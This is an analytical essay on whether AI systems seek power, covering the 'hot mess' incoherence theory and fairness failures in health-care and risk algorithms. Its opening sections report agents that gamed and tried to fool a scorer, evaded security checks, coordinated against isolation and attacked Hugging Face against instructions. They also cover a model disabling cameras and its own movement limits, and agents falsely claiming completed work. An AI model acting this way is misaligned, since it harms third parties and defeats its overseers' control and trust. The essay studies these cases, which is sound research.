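In July 2026 a much more serious case occurred outside any experiment on power-seeking. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents began to communicate,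 although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one.

Perhaps 30% to 40% of the ExploitGym tasks are impossible by the permitted route, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, 89 cited finding solutions or other agents' work, and 66 cited a broader interest in shared infrastructure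 or credentials. An AI system classified these reasons, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classification in detail.

The agents carried out the attack despite clear instructions, which allowed them to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found one agent that refused to take part and none that tried to alert a human. But the set-up contributed to the conflict, because it gave many of the agents tasks they could not complete honestly.

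### Two readings of the incident

On one reading, the agents' failure was a familiar one on a larger scale. Soon after the event, Newport argued in *Did OpenAI’s new model go rogue* that these systems are built to get round restrictions and break into servers in such a test, and that the real fault was OpenAI's sloppiness. The mathematician Ann Dooms, in an article that her university, VUB, republished, also blames technical blunders and says that treating the agents like people shields those blunders from scrutiny. She thinks OpenAI needs a better reward function.

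ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, passes on a neat formula for this reading: the models were misaligned in their means but not in their ends. They wanted to complete the task and took forbidden routes to it. The same post reports the researcher Herbie Bradley's view that reward hacking does not imply the more dangerous traits that instrumental convergence predicts. GPT-5.6 Sol certainly had the habit already. Fortune (2026) notes that METR had found it cheating so often that the organisation could not assess its abilities with confidence.

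The other reading is that acquiring access in order to score well is an example of instrumental convergence. The forum post *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* describes agents so fixed on satisfying their grader that they sought more capabilities to do it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, goes further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), written in a personal capacity. She says the incident feels more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks another jump of this size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, from which they might gradually take control of it. She also says these agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky.

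Some of the reassuring comments came before the investigation and assumed, as Cotra had, that the agents were only looking for test answers. Tampering with the scoring is more ambitious, and it required help from agents that had nothing to gain. But the aim was still a passing score, so correcting that assumption doesn't change the main point of the specification reading.

The agents sought power, since they tried to get access that their task did not require. It is less clear whether they had a convergent drive, because their goals were so similar. They had different programs to break into, but all were trying to get a pass from the same scorer, and nearly all were copies of one model. Their choice of the same means is therefore less surprising than it would be among agents with unrelated goals and different training.

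Some agents also agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their chances or end their runs, because the results would help the others. This counts against a drive for self-preservation, and also against the view that each agent only wanted to complete its own task. The agents may have learned to collaborate in training, as one researcher told the investigators, but the inquiry did not cover this.

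### What would separate the readings

The most direct test would be whether agents keep acquiring access when it no longer helps their score. The incident offers hints on both sides. One leading agent seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no link between the company's systems and its own task, as the specification reading would predict. But many agents built up tools and access for the group with no clear benefit to themselves.

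Researchers could run similar agents on solvable tasks, or give full credit for reporting that a task is impossible. If the attacks disappeared, the faulty test would explain most of what happened. If agents with unrelated goals still gathered access when their work wasn't scored, a general tendency to seek power would be much more plausible.

An agent that wants to keep power has reason to worry about the people who could take it away, so whether agents try to hide from people is also evidence about power-seeking. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often planned to deceive the scorer and evade automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly considered how to escape human notice. They could not rule out that their AI-assisted search had missed stronger cases.

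Training records would help as well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether misbehaviour stems from particular training runs, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The July investigation covered neither question. Even a clear answer to the first might not settle the dispute. If training had rewarded this kind of cheating, those who doubt that AI will seek power would call it a badly specified reward, while those who expect power-seeking would say that rewarding success on long tasks is how a system acquires a drive for power.

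In one of Fangcun's longer tests, from the end of 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite clear instructions not to interfere. It disobeyed to gain a resource, but still for the sake of its task. Fangcun also warns that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

The other finding comes closer to supporting the convergence reading. In an experiment published on 30 November, researchers put five models in charge of a simulated armed robot that had to deliver a parcel. According to the Romanian press report *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026), GPT-5.6 responded to a vandal in three runs by entering a restricted area, disabling the cameras and removing limits on its own movement. The delivery required none of this. But it happened in only a few of the 450 runs, and the vandal may have prompted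 it. GPT-5.6's behavior also depended on how the researchers described the situation. In another scenario, it shot an attacker in seven of ten runs, but in only one of ten when they told it that the events were simulated.

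## Dangerous behaviour that is erratic instead of power-seeking

In the robot experiment, GPT-5.6's behaviour varied between runs and between descriptions of the scene. Behaviour this erratic is dangerous, but it doesn't look like a plan to gain control. Some researchers expect most failures of advanced AI to be erratic in this way. They think a catastrophe would be more like an industrial accident, where a system does something senseless at the wrong moment, than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

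### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher then at Google and now at Anthropic, pointed out that the standard argument for catastrophe assumes a superintelligent system would also be "supercoherent", meaning that it would pursue a well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. The paperclip system has to be supercoherent, or it would abandon its goal before it had wiped out humanity. But humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, and they change their aims and sabotage themselves all the time. He observed that when language models misbehave, they are almost never pursuing a clear alternative goal, and that small changes to the prompt often change what they do. He proposed the "hot mess theory", that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

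Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey. Five volunteers with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein admits that a clever animal may seem incoherent only because people understand less of what it does. The survey shows how a few scientists use these words, which is weak evidence about future AI.

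Sohl-Dickstein considers a takeover by an accidentally misaligned superintelligence unlikely, but he doesn't claim to have ruled it out. He also sees an advantage in incoherence, because developers would notice an incoherent system at every stage, whereas a supercoherent one might seem cooperative until it turned on people.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the co-authors. They gave each model the same task many times, usually 30, and split its errors into bias, the mistake it makes consistently, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

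Error = bias² + variance

Incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score close to 1 means its mistakes are scattered.

On programming tasks, automatic tests check the model's code, and each failed test counts as an error of 1. Suppose a task has four tests and two models attempt it four times each. Model A fails the fourth test every time. Model B fails the first test on its first attempt, the second on its second, and so on. Both fail a quarter of the tests, so both have an average error of 0.25.

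We calculate bias² by squaring the share of attempts that fail each test and averaging over the four tests. For Model A the shares are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so bias² is 0.25, which is all of the error. For Model B each share is 0.25, so bias² is 0.0625 and the rest of the error is variance.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| **Model B** | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |

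Model A probably has a specific misunderstanding that somebody could find and correct. Model B can pass each of the four tests, but never all of them at once. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues applied a version of the same split to the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers.

### Longer reasoning, larger models and harder questions

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They fixed bugs in real software and answered questions about science, general knowledge and safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives.

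On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question and found that the longer half were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter half. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

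The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. On easy questions their mistakes were also more consistent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

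Hägele and colleagues conclude that increasing model size alone is unlikely to make errors coherent, especially since people will give better models longer tasks. For example, suppose an agent makes a random slip in 1% of its steps and never notices. It will finish a 100-step task without a slip about 37% of the time. A better agent that slips in 0.1% of steps will do so about 90% of the time, but if people then give it 1,000-step tasks, the rate falls back to about 37%.

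In a blog summary, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Real examples are less dramatic. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of AI agents with tools and lasting memory, reports that agents often claimed to have done things they had not done. One agent, Ash, said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and then replied to the next person who addressed it.

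### Amodei on strange motives

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power, but he describes a different danger. According to the argument he disputes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, a model learns to seek power in general because developers train it to reach many goals in many environments, and gaining power helps in most of them. The model later seeks power in the real world, at people's expense.

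Amodei thinks this is a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for a proof. After more than a decade of working with AI systems, he distrusts predictions from first principles about what a model will learn from its training. He also objects to the hidden assumption that a model has one narrow goal and will use whatever means serve it. He thinks Anthropic's research suggests that models first learn a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", from human writing, and that later training mostly selects among them. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the means from the goal alone.

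This is a good reason to doubt that power-seeking is inevitable. But a model with no lasting goal might still start seeking power in each new task. The same point comes up in the debate over the shutdown tests, and Amodei allows for it in his own summary.

He takes a more moderate version of the worry seriously. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and he expects some of these behaviours to persist and some to be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves extermination for how it treats animals, or conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by killing all the other players. He says none of these is exactly power-seeking. He also thinks a model might seek power because it has taken on a power-hungry character, not because it has calculated that power would be useful. He considers power-seeking a risk, but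 not an inevitable outcome.

His best evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a bad person, and went on to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by inviting Claude to cheat and explaining that this would help reveal flaws in the environments. The experiment used production environments, so it is harder to dismiss as artificial. The result also suggests that a model's view of itself can lead it to behave badly more widely, without any reasoning that power would be useful.

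Amodei and Sohl-Dickstein both call AI unpredictable, but they mean different things. Sohl-Dickstein expects a system to act differently from one occasion to the next. Amodei worries that developers can't foresee which motives training will produce, and that a model might then act on a bad one quite consistently. He says that models become more coherent over long periods as they become more capable. The failures he fears most are largely what *The Hot Mess of AI* calls bias, meaning consistent error.

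### What test errors reveal about goals

A model that gets a chemistry question wrong usually doesn't know the answer, so its mistake reveals little about its goals. RobertM makes this objection to the experiment with the mathematical function in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. The small models missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, so the fall in bias as they grew is almost no evidence about whether a superintelligent system would have the wrong goal.

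Sohl-Dickstein replied that trends measured in toy AI systems have often held in capable ones, and that he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. But Hägele and colleagues note that bias can arise either because a model misses its training objective or because that objective is not what people intended. They believe the objectives in their tasks were sound, so the trends they measured can't show how models behave when the objective is bad. They worry that bad objectives will become the main source of bias as models improve, and recommend more research on reward hacking and misspecified goals. The Hugging Face attack fits their warning, since hundreds of agents broke the same rules for much the same reasons.

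RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence". A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would score as almost completely incoherent, and he doesn't find that reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein thinks such a model would be much safer than one with mostly bias, because any goal it pursued against its training would be unlikely to stay the same across copies or over time. Another member of the team conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The team then revised the blog post, and Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original's sloppy wording.

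The formula for programming tasks partly supports RobertM's complaint. On a single test that a model either passes or fails, the incoherence score always equals the pass rate. A model that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9, whether its one failure is a slip or deliberate sabotage. RobertM says the paper more or less assumes that models don't deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want. That is true if the tests include the situations in which the model would bring about that outcome, but a careful deceiver would behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested.

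### Whether training for long tasks would make AI consistent

Several critics find the theory hard to reconcile with the great effort AI companies put into building systems that can work reliably on difficult problems for a long time. A commenter on RobertM's post adds that Amodei's image of powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", would need to pursue long and complex goals coherently to get anything useful done.

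Sohl-Dickstein thinks this confuses how many errors a system makes with what kind they are. Companies train models to make fewer errors, but nobody is training them to make one kind instead of the other. He agrees that models will get better at reaching the outcomes they were trained for, but he is asking what their remaining failures will look like.

Part of his own paper suggests an answer less favourable to the hot mess theory. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They expect other ways of correcting errors to reduce incoherence too. If so, the checking and retrying used to make agents reliable will remove scattered mistakes first and leave the consistent ones. Averaging is often impossible in the real world, though, because some actions, such as deleting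 a database, can't be undone.

The evidence that capability itself makes models erratic is weak. RobertM points out that incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments, and that it fell on four of five groups of questions for Google's Gemma 3 models. Sohl-Dickstein finds a clear rise in two of the three settings he counts, but those two are his survey and the experiment with the mathematical function. He now claims only that greater intelligence doesn't consistently reduce incoherence.

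The result for longer reasoning is more solid, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes that agents mostly forget important information they read much earlier. It suggests testing this by repeating the information just before the agent decides. If the agent then acts correctly, forgetting caused the failure, and better engineering might prevent it. Other failures might disappear when the agent has a clear chance to ask for missing information, and only failures that remained after both changes would point to bad values.

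### Whether an erratic system could do irreversible harm

A commenter on the 2023 post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reconstructed its argument as assuming that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. This version of the argument fails because people destroy anthills without any consistent policy on ants. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub therefore thinks it more useful to ask how much a system influences its surroundings than how coherent it is.

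Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated part of this when he suggested that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with an ability of 10 that applies half of it coherently has an effective ability of 5, while a less coherent system with an ability of 100 that applies only a fifth has an effective ability of 20. A sufficiently capable hot mess could therefore still take power from people.

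Incoherence would make a deliberate takeover harder. To take and keep control, a system would have to pursue the same goal through many steps while people tried to stop it, and copies with different goals would get in one another's way. An accident can result from a single bad step, but most accidents, even a nuclear meltdown, leave a society that can recover, so they are not existential catastrophes. A single erratic act could cause an existential catastrophe only if the system controlled something capable of permanent harm on that scale, such as a large nuclear arsenal. Operators can reduce that risk without knowing anything about a system's goals, for instance by requiring human approval for irreversible actions.

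## A health-care algorithm and what fairness researchers conclude from it

A system with no goals of its own can also do serious harm by consistently making the same mistake. In the 2010s, American hospitals chose patients for extra care with an algorithm that did this. It only predicted a number, and did so accurately. Researchers who study fairness in AI often cite the case because the algorithm did what its makers had trained it to do but failed the patients it was supposed to help. Some of them conclude that the hardest part of alignment is deciding who chooses a system's objective and who can challenge that choice.

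### Predicting cost instead of illness

Hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. It was a product of the health company Optum, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

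The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Medical tests also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients than in white patients with the same score.

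The algorithm did not use race. The problem was that its makers had trained it to predict how much a patient would cost in the following year. Cost is a convenient proxy for medical need. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that it sums up a person's needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and requires no cleaning. The algorithm's cost predictions also showed little racial bias. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

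Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work, even when they are insured, and many Black patients distrust the health system or get worse treatment from it. In one trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor. Because less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, an algorithm that used accurate predictions of spending to measure illness was bound to underestimate how sick Black patients were relative to white patients.

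### What a better target would have changed

The study's most quoted result comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues took the group above the 97th percentile and repeatedly replaced its healthier white patients with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off, until patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which cannot be known in advance, so the figure measures the size of the gap rather than what a better algorithm would have achieved.

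The researchers trained three new algorithms on the same data in the same way, changing only the outcome each one was trained to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients that each algorithm rated most at risk.

| Trained to predict | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total cost** | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
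| **Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays)** | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| **Active chronic conditions** | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each target is defensible, and each algorithm predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. Someone comparing the algorithms on accuracy alone could easily have missed that the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

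Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the researchers offered other health organisations free help with removing bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes the question of whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. But *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reports that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models in use. Medical societies have also worked on removing race from clinical formulas. For example, *Promoting Equity In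 Clinical Decision Making* reports that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 against considering race when assessing lung disease. Removing race would not have helped with the hospital algorithm, which already ignored it.

### Why better data may not settle the specification

Obermeyer and colleagues call biases of this kind fixable, and the 84% reduction supports their claim. But even perfect data on everyone's health would not determine which mistakes a system should avoid. This became clear in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend.

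In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because Black and white defendants with that rating reoffended at similar rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that both could be right, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that meets Northpointe's standard must have different error rates for them.

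The proof relies on an equation that holds for any system that sorts people into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who will actually reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the system rates low-risk.
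- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who will not reoffend but whom the system rates high-risk.

Suppose that a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Will reoffend** | 500 | 200 |
| **Correctly rated high-risk (80% of these)** | 400 | 160 |
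| **All rated high-risk (so that 80% are correct)** | 500 | 200 |
| **Wrongly rated high-risk** | 100 | 40 |
| **Will not reoffend** | 500 | 800 |
| **False-positive rate** | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be rated high-risk as a harmless person in group B, although the rating is equally reliable for both groups. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal positive predictive values and false-negative rates, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap further.

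Designers can equalise the error rates, but only by giving up something else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with base rates of 50% and 30%. With the same cut-off for both groups, the false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cut-off from a 50% risk to a 30% risk nearly equalises both kinds of error across the groups. But the equation implies that only about 54% of the flagged people in the second group would then be correctly flagged, down from 68.5%. People in that group with a risk between 30% and 50% would also face consequences that people in the first group with the same risk would not.

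*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that equal false-positive rates can also be a poor proxy for fair treatment. If the police arrested another 500 harmless people from group A and the tool rated them all low-risk, the group's false-positive rate would fall from 20% to 10%. The same 100 people would still be wrongly rated high-risk, and 500 more harmless people would have been arrested.

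More accurate predictions reduce the conflict. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) notes that it disappears for an infallible predictor. With a PPV of 0.98 and an FNR of 0.02, the false-positive rates in the two groups above would be 2% and 0.5%. But nobody can predict crime or illness nearly that well.

The hospital faced the same choice, because the Black patients in the study were sicker on average than the white patients, with 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2. A high-risk rating brings a benefit at the hospital, so the more worrying error is missing someone who needs care, whereas in court it may be detaining someone harmless. Researchers can use data to measure how often each error happens, but not how much it matters. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

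None of this makes alignment impossible, but people hold several ideas of fairness that no imperfect system can satisfy at once, so somebody has to choose between them. An alignment researcher could reasonably object that this choice is an old political problem, separate from the problem of getting a capable system to pursue any chosen objective. Many fairness researchers would agree that the choice is political and add that AI safety researchers have neglected it for that reason.

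### Who chooses the objective, and who can contest it

In 2016 Dario Amodei and five other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which sorted AI accidents by where the technical design went wrong. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of its categories with real failures and found that the technical fault was rarely the main cause.

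In March 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber already had a way to review how operators behaved, but its managers rarely used it, and the official investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

In a second case, the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend cancer treatments. Privacy laws kept Watson from using patient records, so it learned from official guidelines and journal articles as a proxy. Doctors revised the lung cancer guidelines after a striking result in 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, but Watson could not adapt to so few cases. The centre dropped the tool before doctors had used it on patients.

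In other cases the designers got what they wanted but other people were harmed. Netflix improved its recommendations through a public competition that exposed subscribers' private records. Subscribers could sue because American law protects video records unusually well. People worried about screen addiction have no such law, and Raji and Dobbe see little sign that companies have changed their behavior in response to those worries. Because a system can do exactly what its designer intended and still harm other people, Raji and Dobbe want the people it affects to have "meaningful forms of dissent".

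This dispute is partly about the word "alignment". Raji and Dobbe object to judging safety only by whether a system does what its designers intended. If alignment also covers what the affected people want, as in the broader definition, their complaint is about misalignment. Their evidence supports the broader definition. But it comes from a few cases they picked to illustrate the categories, so it cannot show how often institutions rather than software are to blame.

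In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) examined far more cases, 283 from 2012 to 2021, and argued that debates about AI ethics wrongly assume that the technology works. In 2011 the state of Idaho built an algorithm to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The data were so poor that the team threw out two-thirds of the records. When people's allowances suddenly fell, civil liberties lawyers asked how the state had calculated them and learned that the formula was a trade secret. The state disclosed it only after a class action. Even the officials who heard appeals felt they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question a result.

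### What four researchers say about AI that seeks power

Raji and her co-authors call the fear of an agent too intelligent for people to control "extremely premature". They argue that AI would have to work before it could be dangerous by working too well, and that people who worry about misspecified objectives and alignment assume the industry can get AI to carry out "any clearly declared objectives".

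This criticism applies to only part of the alignment literature. In the maze example, a system fails to learn the objective its developers clearly declared, so researchers who worry about such cases don't make the assumption that Raji and her colleagues attribute to them. The charge of prematurity is also much less convincing now. The Hugging Face attack was a loss of control, though not a permanent one, over agents capable enough to do real damage. The claim that many deployed systems don't work may still be true of benefit calculators and police tools.

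Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute and won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, also doubts that AI threatens human existence. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses technology leaders of marketing their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She says they want to regulate themselves and avoid liability under existing laws, which she calls "regulatory capture". Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports her view that talk of future autonomous machines distracts from discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few large companies.

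Gebru may be right about how companies use these warnings, but the warnings could be true whatever the companies' motives are. Some of the people giving the warnings also have little to gain. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to warn the public, and that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for a way to slow development. Still, Gebru's case for holding companies liable for faulty products doesn't depend on the warnings being false.

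The linguist Emily Bender wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with Gebru and two others. The "parrots" are language models, which on this view string words together from patterns in their training text without reference to meaning. This claim is about language and doesn't address instrumental convergence. An agent that breaks into servers does the same damage whether or not it understands what it writes, though someone who accepts the claim may find it odd to say that a language model wants power.

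Margaret Mitchell comes closest to the usual worry about control. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control people cede to a system, the greater the risk to them. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between steps that people have written; at the third, it chooses which tools to use and how; at the fourth, it decides when to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance, and people no longer control what it can do.

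They find no clear benefit in this last step and many foreseeable harms. Errors build up over a long chain of actions, and an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems, and a fully autonomous system might have had nobody to make that check.

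Mitchell and colleagues mention instrumental convergence, noting that actions which each seem safe could combine in harmful ways, and compare this to the paperclip maximiser. The comparison is loose, because harmless steps can add up to an accident even if power isn't useful for anything. Their argument therefore doesn't require a convergent drive, though they don't deny or doubt that one exists. They also use the term "misalignment" without Raji's reservations, and say that if anyone builds artificial general intelligence, people should always keep some control over it.

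Keeping a person in charge may achieve less than they hope. The hospital's doctors could overrule the algorithm but rarely improved on it much. Raji and Dobbe describe a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla driver could have taken over from Autopilot but had relied on it too much to react. Developers also can't always tell in advance which systems are fully autonomous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, where Mitchell and her co-authors worked when they wrote the paper, went past the limits OpenAI had set for them.

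### Whether these harms are local and correctable

Researchers who worry about existential risk can accept all of this and still consider it a smaller problem. A biased algorithm harms particular people in a particular system, and people can find and fix the fault, as Obermeyer's team largely did. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, fears "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", in a statement that Ghaffary quotes. Even a very unjust hospital programme is not an existential catastrophe by that standard.

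Fairness researchers have good reason to dispute the word "local", because cost was the standard target across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The same mistake could therefore affect patients across the country, and no single hospital would have seen anything unusual in its own results.

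Correction is also less automatic than the objection suggests. Outsiders can rarely examine commercial algorithms, and Obermeyer's team found the cause only because it had unusual access to the inputs, the target and the patients' later health. Elsewhere, people have had to prove a system wrong from the outside, and Raji and colleagues collected several examples:

- Michigan's fraud detector falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One man, Brian Russell, went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him.
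- In Britain a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams and classed 97% of the tests as invalid or questionable. The government began cancelling visas. Of the 12,500 people who appealed their immigration decisions, 3,600 won, and only a fraction of those did so by disproving the accusation.
- An Indiana governor kept an automated welfare system going under a $1.4 billion contract, although it had increased denials of applications by 54%.

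These cases show that a fault can be technically easy to correct and still persist because the people it harms have no power over those who run the system. They don't show that it would persist forever, since Russell cleared his name and a court forced Idaho to disclose its formula. Anyone who claims that such failures pose an existential risk would have to argue either that many of them together could cause a collapse, as Kasirzadeh does, or that people could lose the courts, data and political influence they now use to correct them.

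## Optimising what can be measured until people lose control

To correct a harmful system, people have to notice the harm, find its cause and have enough influence to change the system. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues that people could gradually lose these abilities as AI gets better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. He thinks catastrophe probably won't follow the familiar picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. Part I, which he calls "going out with a whimper", relies mainly on proxies and very powerful trial and error. Part II adds AI systems that seek influence.

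### How measurable goals take over

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. She can try many messages and count which ones work, or build a model that predicts Bob's reactions and search for a message that succeeds. But if she wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, she has nothing to count. Trial and error works for goals that people can measure easily and soon, but works badly for other goals, where someone has to understand why an action would have good results. Christiano's other examples include the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between improving people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

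The measurable goal in each pair was always easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap because it can try far more strategies than any campaign team.

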